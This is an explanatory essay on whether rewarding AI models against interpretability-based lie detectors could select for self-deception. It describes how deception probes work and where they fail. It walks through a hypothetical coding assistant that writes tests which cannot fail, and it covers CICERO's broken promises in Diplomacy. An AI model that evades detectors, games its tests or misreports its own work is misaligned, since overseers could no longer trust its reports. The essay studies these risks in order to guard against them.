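# Could inspecting an AI's internal states during training select for self-deception?

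## The argument in brief, and what a reader needs to follow it

A language model computes many numbers between reading a prompt and writing its reply, and researchers can find signs of dishonesty in those numbers. Developers can use these signs to check a model before they release it. They can also use them in training, so that a model that shows signs of dishonesty scores lower and changes as a result. One argument against using them in training is that this might favour self-deception over honesty. Suppose training penalises visible dishonesty inside the model but still rewards what the dishonesty achieved, such as a user wrongly believing that a job is done. A model that admits the job isn't done loses that reward, while a model that hides the signs keeps it. A model can also keep the reward if it has no signs to hide because it believes its own false account of what it is doing and reports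 that account sincerely, while other processing continues to earn the reward.

The argument borrows from a theory of human evolution in which people became better at deceiving others by deceiving themselves. No single source makes the whole argument for AI. It starts from an incentive that Cundy and Gleave (2025) describe in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, which is that when training uses a lie detector, lies the detector misses still earn the most reward. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* argues that selecting against deceptive thoughts leaves a kind of deception that no search for deceptive thinking can catch, because the process that found the deceptive strategy ran outside the system's own thinking. The last step, to a system that sincerely holds a false picture of itself, appears mostly as a remark in online discussions, and any full statement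 of it is a reconstruction.

### What a probe reads

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model passes a list of numbers, usually thousands long, through a series of layers that each change the list. These lists are the model's internal states, or activations. They differ from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because the model computes activations anew for each prompt while the weights stay the same.

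The researcher Neel Nanda has described AI models as things people "grow" rather than design, a description he discussed in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, so researchers in a field called interpretability study its internal states to work out what it represents or computes.

The simplest tool in the field is the probe, a small classifier that takes internal states and returns a score. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to build a deception probe. Researchers start with about 200 short factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They run each statement through the model twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They supply the statement as though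 the model had written it, so only the instruction differs. They record the internal states at one layer (layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google) for every token except the last five. They leave those out because the sentence becomes true or false at its end, and the probe should detect the intention set by the instruction, not the truth of the sentence.

Averaging over the remaining tokens gives one list of numbers, *h*, for each example. A logistic regression then looks for a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

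p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out close to 1 after the deceptive instruction and close to 0 after the honest one. The term w·h is just a weighted sum of the internal states. On new text the same formula yields the deception score. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) follows nearly the same recipe with 306 pairs, except that the probe there scores every token of a reply and the average of those scores becomes the verdict on the whole.

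Natarajan and colleagues scored their probes by the chance that a randomly picked deceptive reply rates higher than a randomly picked honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The standard probe averaged 0.689 over ten test sets. It reached 0.984 where the prompt told the model to lie, but fell to 0.374, worse than guessing, where the prompt put the model under pressure to contradict facts it knew. The wording of the two instructions mattered far more than any other choice in building the probe. It explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, against 2.7% for the choice of layer. Matching the wording to the kind of deception raised the average to 0.797, although Natarajan and colleagues could pick the best match only by already knowing which replies were deceptive. Probes trained on examples of the same kind as the test did almost perfectly on nine of the ten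 sets. So the signal seems to be there, but a probe finds it reliably only when its training examples resemble the lie in question. This matters for the argument about self-deception because dishonesty could shift into forms the detector misses.

There is also some doubt about what the recipe captures. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) asks whether a model instructed to play a deceptive character has any deceptive intent, or is only following instructions inside a fiction. The standard training examples rely on this kind of instructed role-play.

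### How reward changes a model

Reward training starts from a model that can already write. The model produces several replies to the same prompt, some procedure scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that replies that score above the group's average become more probable and those that score below it less probable. This cycle, called the training loop, repeats many times. Cundy and Gleave used an algorithm of this type and added a common penalty for drift. Training then maximises R − βD, where R is the reward, D measures how far the model's replies have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

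The procedure doesn't account for why a reply scored well. For example, Cundy writes in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that if a model finds it easier to trick the user into thinking it has solved a task than to solve it, training that only rewards pleasing the user will reinforce the trick.

Adding a lie detector changes the scores but not the training procedure. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a truthful reply earned 1 point, a lie that the detector caught lost 1 point, and a lie that it missed earned 2. The missed lie earned more because they assumed that cheap human raters prefer a lie when they don't recognise it as one. Imagine a group of four replies with one caught lie, two truthful answers and one missed lie. The average score is 0.75. The caught lie is 1.75 below average, each truthful answer is 0.25 above it, and the missed lie is 1.25 above it. The update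 therefore discourages the caught lie most strongly, and it favours the missed lie five times as strongly as a truthful answer. If the detector had caught both lies, the update would have favoured only the truthful answers. Selection pressure, in this setting, means the systematic tendency of such updates to strengthen some variants over others, and its direction here depends on what the detector misses.

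### Audit and training loop

A probe can be used to audit a model or to train it. In an audit, people use the probe's score to decide whether to release the model, investigate it or start again. When the probe is used in training, its score goes into the reward and so changes the model directly. A post on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes both uses for a related tool, an honest version of a model that reports on the original. Developers could use it to audit the original before deployment or, "more ambitiously (and speculatively)", let its assessments influence the rewards during training.

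Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, is an example of an audit. *Section 4a* is a third-party summary of the alignment chapter in that model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes about a model). It reports that researchers regularly found internal representations of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was misbehaving, even when its chain of thought, the text a model writes as its reasoning before it answers, showed no sign of them.

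One example of interpretability tools in the training loop comes from Goodfire, a company whose essay on "intentional design" commits it to using such tools to shape training. In *Features as Rewards*, its researchers Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built probes that estimate whether a factual claim in a model's answer is invented, and whether a retraction or correction repairs it. They then used the repair scores as reward for Gemma 3 12B. The resulting system was 58% less likely to invent claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model inventing less as it wrote, and the rest came from the retractions and corrections it made when the probes flagged a claim.

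Prasad and colleagues' set-up is limited in what it can show about self-deception because, during training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original model rather than the model being trained. The model therefore could not increase its reward by changing its internal states alone. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model, and they used it only to label training data. The argument applies most directly when the detector reads the model being trained.

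An audit can also exert some selection pressure if a developer discards every model that fails and trains another until one passes, but it selects much more slowly than training does and from far fewer variants.

### An assistant that says it tests its code

A hypothetical coding assistant tells its users that it tests its code thoroughly. During training, it earned reward whenever its work included tests that passed, but nobody checked whether those tests could fail. Over many rounds, training strengthened any behavior that made the work look tested, including writing tests so weak that broken code would pass them.

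The behaviour is fairly easy to produce on purpose. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026) built a model that does this. Given a simple programming problem with a single test case, it hard-codes the answer to that case and adds a dubious argument for not writing a general solution. The argument convinced a weak monitoring model, Llama 3.1 8B, even after the team had told it to look for hard-coding.

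The coding assistant's report, driving computation and self-model may not match. Its report is what it tells the user, "I test my code thoroughly." Its driving computation is the internal processing that causes it to write the tests it writes. Its self-model is what it represents about its own aims, reasons and future behaviour, such as "I test thoroughly" or "my tests are for show". Saying that the assistant believes its report is shorthand for the report matching the self-model, though both can be wrong about the driving computation.

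A gap between what a model can report about itself and what drives it may appear without any special training. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with one option starred, after examples that taught them to treat the star as a sign of the right answer. The models sometimes chose a wrong starred option and justified it from the subject matter without mentioning the star. The researchers had labelled these cases as lies, but they also suggested that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the star's influence. In that case, the model would be making up a plausible reason without concealing anything. They did not test this, and it is one of three explanations they gave for why their detectors (models fine-tuned to say whether they had lied, not probes) did poorly on unfamiliar kinds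 of lie.

Now add a detector to the assistant's training. It lowers the reward whenever the assistant claims to test thoroughly while representing its tests as being for show. Work that merely looks tested still earns its reward. The pressure has three possible outcomes:

- Honesty: the assistant starts to test properly, or it admits that it does not.
- Concealed deception: it represents its tests as being for show and says otherwise, and the detector fails to register this.
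- Self-deception: it represents itself as a thorough tester and says so sincerely, while the driving computation goes on producing tests that only look like tests.

Cundy and Gleave's experiments produced honesty under some conditions and evasion under others, where deception rates were over 85%. They counted a reply as deceptive when it contradicted earlier material in the conversation. This measures false statements well but doesn't show what the model represented while making them, so we can't tell from the results whether the model was concealing its deception or deceiving itself.

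The difference has practical consequences because the obvious checks all test for sincerity. If asked whether it tests its code, the self-deceived assistant will say yes and mean it. If a check then looks at whether it believes that answer, the answer will match its self-model. Under Hopkins and colleagues' definition, a model lies only if it says something false while knowing that it is false, so the assistant is not lying. FAR.AI's team argue for looking inside models because they expect strategic deception to need a strong internal representation of the truth being concealed. The self-deceived assistant has no such truth in its self-model, but its users still get untested code. Its internal states still contain the computation that drives this behavior, which a method could in principle find by looking for what causes the weak tests instead of for signs of lying.

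## What would count as self-deception in an AI system

Philosophers disagree about what self-deception is even in people, so it isn't obvious that the coding assistant qualifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal description in which a motive or emotion leads a person to form and keep a false belief despite evidence against it, and the person may act in ways that suggest they know better. Philosophers dispute whether self-deceivers must also know the truth at some level, and whether they must intend to fool themselves. If neither is necessary, a language model could qualify much more easily.

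### Two paradoxes and how philosophers avoid them

Intentionalists treat self-deception as a lie in which the liar and the victim are the same person. A liar knows that a claim is false and intends someone else to believe it. Applying this model to one person creates two paradoxes. The static paradox is that the self-deceiver would have to believe the claim and its opposite at the same time. The dynamic paradox is that she would have to carry out a plan to trick herself, and it is hard to see how the trick could work if she knows the plan.

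Intentionalists usually respond by dividing the person. Some divide her over time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an official who has broken the law destroys the records and writes false diary entries, expecting to forget that she did so. When investigators arrive a year later, she has forgotten, and the false evidence convinces her that she is innocent. Other intentionalists divide the mind into parts, so that one part deceives another. Even intentionalists are reluctant to posit divisions that explain nothing else about the mind.

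Deflationists drop the comparison with lying. The philosopher Alfred Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, points out that people can deceive others without knowing the truth or meaning to mislead. He once told his son that some keys were on his desk, wrongly believing it himself, and so caused a false belief by accident. He proposes four conditions that together are enough for someone to be self-deceived in acquiring a belief:

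- The belief is false.
- The person's motives bias how they treat the relevant data.
- This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a normal way rather than through some freak chain of events.
- The data that the person has support the opposite belief better.

None of these requires the person to know the truth or to plan anything. Mele supports the account with an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, while consumption made much less difference among the men. When the article described a milder danger, the gap among the women disappeared. The heavy consumers may have looked harder for flaws in the article, or read it less carefully, but they could have done either without deciding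 to protect a belief.

Critics reply that people often want something to be true without coming to believe it, so a desire can't be the whole explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele answers that bias depends on how much a mistake would harm the person. A chocolate lover may easily believe that his favourite brand treats its farmers well. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, where being wrong would damage his credibility, he would take the evidence more seriously. This doesn't predict every case, but it suggests that we should expect self-deception when believing a comfortable falsehood has few bad consequences for the person and accepting the truth has serious ones.

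### Which account could apply to a machine

The deflationary account is easier to apply to a machine because it requires only a false belief and a bias that explains it. "Belief" and "bias" still need to be defined in a way that doesn't assume consciousness.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) offers a rough test for belief. It suggests that a good method would attribute beliefs that predict what a system does when it acts competently, and that correspond naturally to the computations causing its behaviour. The coding assistant is hard to classify under this test. "I test thoroughly" predicts how it will answer questions about its tests, but not the tests it writes, so someone could deny that it really believes this. Philosophers have the same argument about people. Some hold that self-deceivers don't believe the comforting claim, only that they believe it. Talking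 about a self-model instead of a belief avoids some of this dispute.

Motivation is harder to attribute to an AI system. Deflationists don't always need an intention, since they can explain a biased belief by what it does for the person, such as reducing a parent's fear that her daughter has learning difficulties. Reward can play a similar role in training, where a false representation can stay in the model because it led to higher reward. But a person's motives are her own, whereas developers choose the reward, so one could reasonably say that the training deceived the model rather than that the model deceived itself. "Self-deception" is a stretch in this respect, although people who rely on the model's account of itself are misinformed either way.

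Mele later added two conditions that would be harder for a machine to meet. One is that the person consciously believes there is a significant chance that the belief is false. The other is that the person reached the belief through reflective reasoning that they wrongly think is sound. Applying the first to a language model would require a view about machine consciousness. But Mele intends the conditions to be jointly sufficient, not necessary, so a system that fails one of them could still be self-deceived.

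An intentionalist account could also fit some machines. A model that keeps notes between sessions could leave itself false ones, much as the official does with her diary. Evans and colleagues mention the possibility of AI systems that change their own beliefs whenever they intend to state a falsehood. But such a system would represent the truth at least while making the plan, and a detector could find that representation.

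Mele makes a related point about people in reply to Robert Trivers, a biologist who proposed that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Trivers had accepted a definition on which self-deceivers unconsciously hold a true belief. The evidence for that definition included experiments in which people failed to recognise recordings of their own voices but still showed the skin responses that usually accompany recognition. Mele doubts that these responses show belief, but argues that if they do, an unconscious true belief could give a deceiver away, so natural selection should favour deceivers without one. Likewise, if inspecting an AI's internal states during training selects for self-deception, it should select for the deflationary kind, in which the system has no hidden true belief about itself that a detector could find.

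### Sincerity, accuracy and reward

The first step in telling whether an AI system is lying, honest, mistaken or self-deceived is to compare its report with its self-model, and its self-model with the computation that drives its behavior. The table makes these comparisons for the coding assistant.

| | Accurate self-model | Inaccurate self-model |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere report** | Honesty: it says its tests are for show, represents them that way, and is right | Plain error or self-deception: it says it tests thoroughly and represents itself as thorough, but its tests could never fail |
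| **Insincere report** | Lying: it says it tests thoroughly but correctly represents its tests as being for show | A lie that happens to be true: it says it tests thoroughly and represents its tests as being for show, but they would catch real faults |

A detector that measured sincerity perfectly would separate the top row from the bottom row, but not the cells within a row.

Self-deception, in the sense that matters here, is a sincere report from an inaccurate self-model, where the inaccuracy persists because it earned reward. This last condition separates self-deception from plain error. Suppose the assistant overrates its tests because it learned from text by programmers who overrate theirs, and this never affected its score. The assistant is mistaken, but an accurate self-model would have scored just as well. It would be self-deceived if training had kept the flattering self-model because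 versions of the assistant with an accurate one lost reward.

To count as self-deception, the inaccuracy has to affect the reward the model earns. If training rewards fast code and the assistant also happens to overrate its tests, that mistake doesn't count, because it didn't contribute to the reward.

Under this condition, two models could have exactly the same weights, yet one would be mistaken and the other self-deceived, because they acquired those weights differently. The difference should matter if someone tries to correct both models and then continues training them. If a self-model became inaccurate because the inaccuracy increased reward, the same reward may make it inaccurate again. The reward should not bring back an inaccuracy that never increased it.

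The definition is also narrower than Mele's four conditions, which don't require a false belief about oneself. Richard Holton objects to them for this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that someone who openly admits to ignoring evidence against a cherished belief is wilfully ignorant but not self-deceived, because she is right about what she is doing. By the same reasoning, a sales model that training has led to believe false claims about a product is deluded about the product, but it is self-deceived in the narrower sense only if it also misrepresents itself, for instance as a neutral adviser.

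### Two definitions of AI deception

Researchers' definitions of AI deception differ on whether the self-deceived assistant counts as deceptive. Evans and colleagues would count its claim as a lie, even though the assistant is sincere. They define an AI lie as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true. In their more precise version, a statement is a lie if it would change with what benefits the system but would hardly change with the facts. The assistant would say "I test thoroughly" whether or not its tests were any good, as long as saying so earned reward.

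The paper acknowledges that this use of "lying" is broader than the ordinary meaning. People with self-serving biases also say what suits them without meaning to deceive, and the paper doesn't call all of that lying. It extends the word because AI systems may show the same tendency much more strongly.

*Truthful AI* also comes close to making the argument about self-deception. It calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, undeluded if it believes only what is true, and truthful if it states only what is true:

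- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- Undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)
- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)

A system that is honest and free of delusions must be truthful. If training rewards a false statement and also enforces honesty, the system can meet both demands only by believing the falsehood. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion" and say that training could cause it unintentionally. Their argument covers false beliefs about anything, including the system itself.

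They conclude that standards for AI should test whether statements are true, not only whether the system believes them. Some statements are easier to test than others. A reviewer can break the assistant's code on purpose and see whether its tests catch the error. A claim like "I have no aim except to help you" is much harder to check, because the reviewer would need to know the system's aims, which is what they hoped to learn from the claim.

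Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, defines strategic deception in *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) as "attempting to systematically cause a false belief in another entity" to achieve some outcome. The attempt has to be goal-directed, so a model that flatters users only because of patterns in its training data doesn't count, unless there is evidence that the flattery serves a goal. Whether the definition covers the assistant therefore depends on the computation that drives its behaviour. If the assistant writes weak tests out of something like habit, it isn't strategically deceptive. If a part of the assistant that is missing from its self-model works flexibly to convince each user, it may be.

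It is unclear whether a sincere speaker can meet this definition. Apollo Research started from an earlier definition that required the deceiver not to believe the claim, and removed that requirement for two reasons. A deceiver might only suspect that a claim is false, and Apollo thought readers would naturally take its wording to include the requirement anyway. The second reason suggests that Apollo didn't have sincere deceivers in mind.

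Their related notion of deceptive alignment fits the assistant even less well. It describes an AI that hides its goals because it understands that its designers might otherwise stop it, and so behaves better when it thinks it is being watched. An assistant that represents itself as thorough sees no reason to behave differently under observation, so comparing its behaviour with and without apparent oversight might show nothing wrong.

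### CICERO, a system that kept changing its plans

CICERO is a useful test because its plans and its messages come from separate parts of the system. Meta built it to play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately in pairs, make agreements that aren't binding, and then all submit their moves at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that CICERO, playing anonymously in 40 online games, averaged a score of 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents.

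CICERO's planner predicts the other players' moves from the board and the conversations, then chooses a move for CICERO and a move to seek from the player it is messaging. Bakhtin and colleagues call this pair of moves an intent. A language model turns the intent into a message, and several filters determine whether CICERO sends it. CICERO recalculates the plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its move from the latest plan.

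The language model learned from messages in 40,408 human games, and human players lie. If the researchers had labelled each message with the move its sender really made, the model could have learned to write friendly messages when planning an attack. Instead, they trained another model to infer the moves each message implied, using only games in which a lie detector classified the players as truthful. The inferred moves served as labels, which were meant to capture what both players would most likely do if the conversation stopped there (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). The language model therefore learned to express whatever plan it received. Before any filtering, experts judged about 93% of its messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a version that saw neither the plan nor the board.

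So CICERO's messages about the current turn were mostly sincere, if we treat the plan as its self-model. But the language model also received predicted moves for later turns, which came from a model that imitated human players, not from the planner. A promise about next year could therefore reflect what a typical human would do in CICERO's position, even though the planner would later choose the actual move.

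Participants in an online discussion disagreed about how to describe this. One argued that CICERO never lies about its intentions but betrays people when those intentions change, so searching its internals for deception would find nothing. On this view, deception requires only that CICERO mispredict its own behaviour, and it predicts too much cooperation because that makes its messages more convincing. This participant suspected that removing visible signs of deception from other systems would produce the same result, as long as deception remained useful. Another replied that CICERO honestly reports its current plan and just doesn't look far ahead. They compared the language model to a press secretary who hears only the current plan, and doubted that CICERO meaningfully predicts its own future behaviour. They expected a system with a better self-model to replace accidental deception with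 deliberate deception, since winning the game requires some deception.

CICERO's design gives each of them some support. Bakhtin and colleagues confirm that CICERO reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn and didn't model how its messages would affect relationships over a whole game, which fits the press-secretary description. But the imitated moves for later turns do amount to a prediction of CICERO's own behaviour, made by a model that doesn't control that behaviour.

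Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, reject both of these charitable readings. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the area, and reported to Germany that England believed this. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because CICERO approached England only after making the plan with Germany.

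This evidence against CICERO isn't conclusive. CICERO recalculated its plan after every message, so the plan could have changed while it was talking to England and then changed back. The message could also have contradicted the plan by mistake. The filter for such contradictions caught only 65% of them in a test. Another filter estimated how a message would affect the other players' moves and removed messages that made CICERO's planned move less valuable. A mistaken message that happened to reassure the victim of an attack could easily pass that filter. A transcript can't settle which of these happened because it doesn't include CICERO's plans.

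Other researchers judge CICERO by outcomes. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth, and they don't require the system to have beliefs or goals. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies CICERO as deceptive because of what it led people to accept, even though its designers aimed for honesty. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) looks for deception by comparing what CICERO's messages committed it to with the moves it made. This can identify a broken promise, but not whether CICERO planned to keep the promise when it made it.

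By the three conditions, CICERO was probably not self-deceived. Its reports were mostly sincere, and its predictions about later turns were probably inaccurate in some cases, but nothing in its training rewarded that inaccuracy. The language model learned by imitating human messages, and the reinforcement learning that trained the planner didn't simulate conversations, so an overly cooperative prediction never earned reward by winning a partner's trust. CICERO could have acquired self-deception indirectly if human players make promises they sincerely but wrongly expect to keep, because such promises work on other humans, and CICERO copied them. Without evidence for this, its broken promises look like sincere errors, apart from some messages that were already false when it sent them.

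### Changed values and missing self-knowledge

Suppose the coding assistant responds to the detector's penalty by starting to test properly, and its self-model changes to match. When it now says sincerely that it tests thoroughly, it is being honest. The new self-model arose under pressure and earned reward, but that alone is no reason to suspect self-deception, because the self-model is accurate. However, the self-deceived assistant would give the same report just as sincerely, and might have gone through the same training.

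The change could also be partial. The assistant might test properly on the kinds of task that appeared in training and go back to weak tests elsewhere. Its claim "I test thoroughly" would then be accurate only for the kinds of task seen in training. Whether it was self-deceived about the rest would depend on whether training had rewarded the overgeneral claim more than an accurate one or had just never corrected it.

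A model might also never have learned what drives it. Mele describes a woman, Ann, who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love and thinks they would love a successful lawyer. She sincerely believes that she is going only because she wants to practise law, and has no contrary belief at any level. A language model could be in a similar position, as Hopkins and colleagues suggested of the models that followed a starred option without mentioning the star. If the model represents some other reason as the real one, it is sincere but inaccurate. It is simply mistaken unless the false reason earned reward that the true one would have lost.

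Some models may not represent their reasons at all. Park and colleagues report that when CICERO broke an agreement with Russia and the human playing Russia asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it. CICERO's language model received the planned moves but not the calculations behind them, so it probably wrote the kind of excuse a human player would write. CICERO had no model of its own reasons that the excuse could match or contradict, so the excuse was neither sincere nor insincere and doesn't fit in the table.

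A lack of self-knowledge could still become self-deception later. If training rewarded confident explanations and penalised "I don't know why I did that", a model might come to represent its made-up reasons as its real ones, and keep doing so because training rewarded it.

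## How lie detection may have produced human self-deception

The idea that lie detection could favour self-deception comes from Robert Trivers, the biologist whose definition Mele disputed. In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, he suggested that if animals often deceive one another, natural selection should make them good at spotting deception. That should favour some self-deception, because an animal that doesn't know its own motives can't betray them. Trivers took this as a reason to doubt that natural selection always produces more accurate minds.

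Trivers later developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). They argue that deception benefits the deceiver, so other people get better at detecting and punishing it. People who lie knowingly tend to give themselves away, so someone who believes the falsehood shows fewer signs of lying and deceives more successfully.

### Why believing the lie could pay

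The claim that deception benefits the deceiver even when others watch for it doesn't depend on self-deception, and biologists have modelled it separately. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) models a large population whose members meet repeatedly in pairs. Helping lowers the helper's fitness by *c* and raises the partner's by *b*. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help others. Open cheats never help, but cooperators help them by mistake in a fraction *s* of meetings. Deceivers also never help, but they hide this, which lowers their fitness by *d*, and cooperators fail to see through them with probability *q*.

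When nearly everyone is a cooperator, a cooperator earns b − c per round and a rare deceiver earns

b(q + s − qs) − d

The term in brackets is how often cooperators help a deceiver, either because the disguise works or by mistake. Suppose b is 1.5, c is 0.5 and s is 0.2. A cooperator then earns 1 and an open cheat earns 0.3. If cooperators miss 80% of deceivers, a deceiver earns 1.26 − d, so deceivers spread as long as hiding lowers a deceiver's payoff by less than 0.26. If cooperators miss only 50%, a deceiver earns 0.9 − d and can't spread.

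If cooperators detect deception at a fixed rate, successful deceivers replace the cooperators they were exploiting. Open cheats then replace the deceivers, because there is no one left to fool and hiding their cheating is wasted effort. McNally and Jackson found that deceivers and cooperators could coexist if cooperators became better at spotting deception as it became more common.

Anything that raises q or lowers d helps a deceiver, and self-deception could do both. It would raise q if a speaker who believes what they say is harder to catch, and lower d if telling one story takes less effort than managing two. McNally and Jackson mention Trivers's theory as one way deception could escape notice, although their model doesn't include self-deception.

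McNally and Jackson also compared 24 species of non-human primate. They scored each species from 0 to 3 according to whether it forms coalitions, shares food and helps to raise others' young, and counted reports of deception within the species. More cooperative species had more reported deception, even after they controlled for brain proportions, evolutionary relatedness and how much researchers had studied each species. Most of the reports were anecdotes from people who watched the animals, so McNally and Jackson treat the result as initial support. The result concerns deception in general and is not evidence that any of these animals deceived themselves.

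The theory's explanation of self-deception is based on how liars give themselves away. A liar may be nervous about being caught. She may also try to control her face and voice, which can make her seem stiff or change her pitch. And she has to remember the truth while inventing a false account that fits everything she has already said, and that mental effort may make her hesitate. Someone who believes the false account has no lie to be nervous about, doesn't need to control her face and voice, and has only one account to remember.

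Von Hippel and Trivers add two benefits. Self-deception spares the deceiver the mental effort of knowingly lying, whether or not anyone would have noticed that effort. It can also reduce the punishment if the truth comes out, because people are more forgiving of someone who seems to have made an honest mistake.

They also argue that people who think too highly of themselves gain socially by appearing more confident than they should be. This could work even on listeners who aren't looking for lies. An employer may hire the more confident candidate without ever wondering whether either one is lying. Evidence that overconfidence impresses people supports the claim that false beliefs can be socially useful, but it doesn't show that lie detection made them useful.

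### How the bias gets in and what happens to the truth

Von Hippel and Trivers argue that people can deceive themselves when they look for information, interpret it or remember it. Suppose a man selling a car has heard a faint noise from the gearbox. He could avoid taking the car to a mechanic, decide that the noise is normal in cold weather, or have forgotten the noise by the time a buyer asks. In each case he can sincerely say that he knows of no problem with the car.

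They draw on older psychology experiments that show each kind of bias. Ditto and Lopez (1992), in *Motivated skepticism*, had students test their saliva with a strip of paper that supposedly revealed an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Students told that this was bad news waited longer to accept the result than students told that it was good news. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, studied interpretation by giving supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite findings about whether it deters crime. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing. Conway and Ross (1984), in *Getting what you want by revising what you had*, studied memory in students who had taken a study skills course that did little to improve their skills. Afterwards, these students remembered their original skills as worse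 than they had rated them at the time, which made it look as though the course had worked.

The people in these experiments had no one else to deceive. One published response to von Hippel and Trivers made the same objection to their evidence in general, which mostly concerned how people influence their own beliefs rather than how those beliefs affect others. The experiments show that people can deceive themselves, but not that this ability evolved to help them deceive others.

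The stage at which the bias enters affects whether the truth survives anywhere in the person's mind. If the seller never visits a mechanic, he never learns that the gearbox is failing. If he explains the noise away, he may keep the evidence without ever drawing the conclusion. But if he knew about the fault and forgot it, some trace of it could remain. Von Hippel and Trivers think this often happens. To explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived, they point to divisions in the mind that psychologists had already studied, such as those between conscious and unconscious memories, conscious and unconscious attitudes, and automatic and controlled processes. The false version could be conscious while the true one stays outside awareness.

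People who have only pushed the truth out of mind can still act on it or recover it later. Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, describe a version of the theory in which the true information returns to consciousness once there is no more reason to deceive. But as Mele pointed out, a hidden true belief could give the deceiver away. People who never learned the truth avoid that risk, but they have no truth to recover. Von Hippel and Trivers's theory allows for both kinds of self-deception and doesn't predict how common each should be.

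### Overconfident students and their classmates

Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, tested the theory in university tutorials. The participants were 73 first-year students at two London universities, 71 of whom had known no one in their tutorial group before starting university three weeks earlier. After the first tutorial, the students privately predicted the grade and rank that every participating group member, including themselves, would get on the next assignment. They earned £1 for each exactly correct prediction, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

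Lamba and Nityananda measured self-deception as the grade a student predicted for themselves minus their actual grade, and deception as the median of their classmates' predictions for them minus that same grade. A student who predicted a grade two higher than she received would score 2 for self-deception. If her classmates' median prediction for her was one grade too high, she would score 1 for deception. Because both measures subtract the same grade, they would tend to rise and fall together even if students' views of themselves had no effect on their classmates' predictions. Lamba and Nityananda therefore controlled for the actual grade.

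The two measures were still correlated, at 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When Lamba and Nityananda repeated the exercise about six weeks later, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.47, so the relationship did not weaken as the students got to know each other better. Across both rounds, the students' errors about themselves accounted for between about a tenth and just over a fifth of the variation in their classmates' errors about them.

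This association is real, but it has several possible explanations. If a student happened to speak well in the first tutorial, she and her classmates might each conclude from this that she was good at the subject, without her self-rating influencing theirs. The measure of self-deception also includes mistakes a student makes about her own grade for any reason, so it would count much of what the previous section called plain error. Similarly, the measure of deception can count cases in which no one deceived anybody.

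The students who underrated themselves also fit the theory poorly. Their classmates underrated them too, which suggests that people broadly accept others' self-assessments. But it isn't clear what these students gained by underrating themselves. Lamba and Nityananda suggest that looking weak might help someone avoid conflict or extra work. That may be true in some settings, but a theory that explains both overconfidence and underconfidence is harder to test.

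### Experiments that pay people to persuade

Other researchers have addressed the problem of cause and effect by randomly assigning people a reason to persuade. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, asked 306 people to watch videos of a man called Mark and then write about him. They offered some participants money for convincing readers that Mark was likeable, offered others money for convincing readers that he wasn't, and asked a third group only to describe him as they saw him. Participants could stop watching whenever they wanted. Some saw Mark behave well in the early videos and badly in the later ones, and others saw the reverse.

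People with a reason to praise Mark stopped looking at evidence about him sooner if the good behaviour came first, without waiting to see whether later evidence would differ. They also came to like Mark more, and other participants found their essays more persuasive. The reverse happened among people with a reason to criticise him. Like the car seller who never visits a mechanic, the participants avoided evidence that they would otherwise have had to leave out.

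However, Smith and colleagues' participants persuaded people in writing. Readers couldn't see a nervous face or hear a strained voice, so the advantage of believing the essay can't have come from hiding those signs. Writers who believe what they write may choose better arguments or commit to them more fully, which is a benefit of self-deception that the theory of leaked cues doesn't describe.

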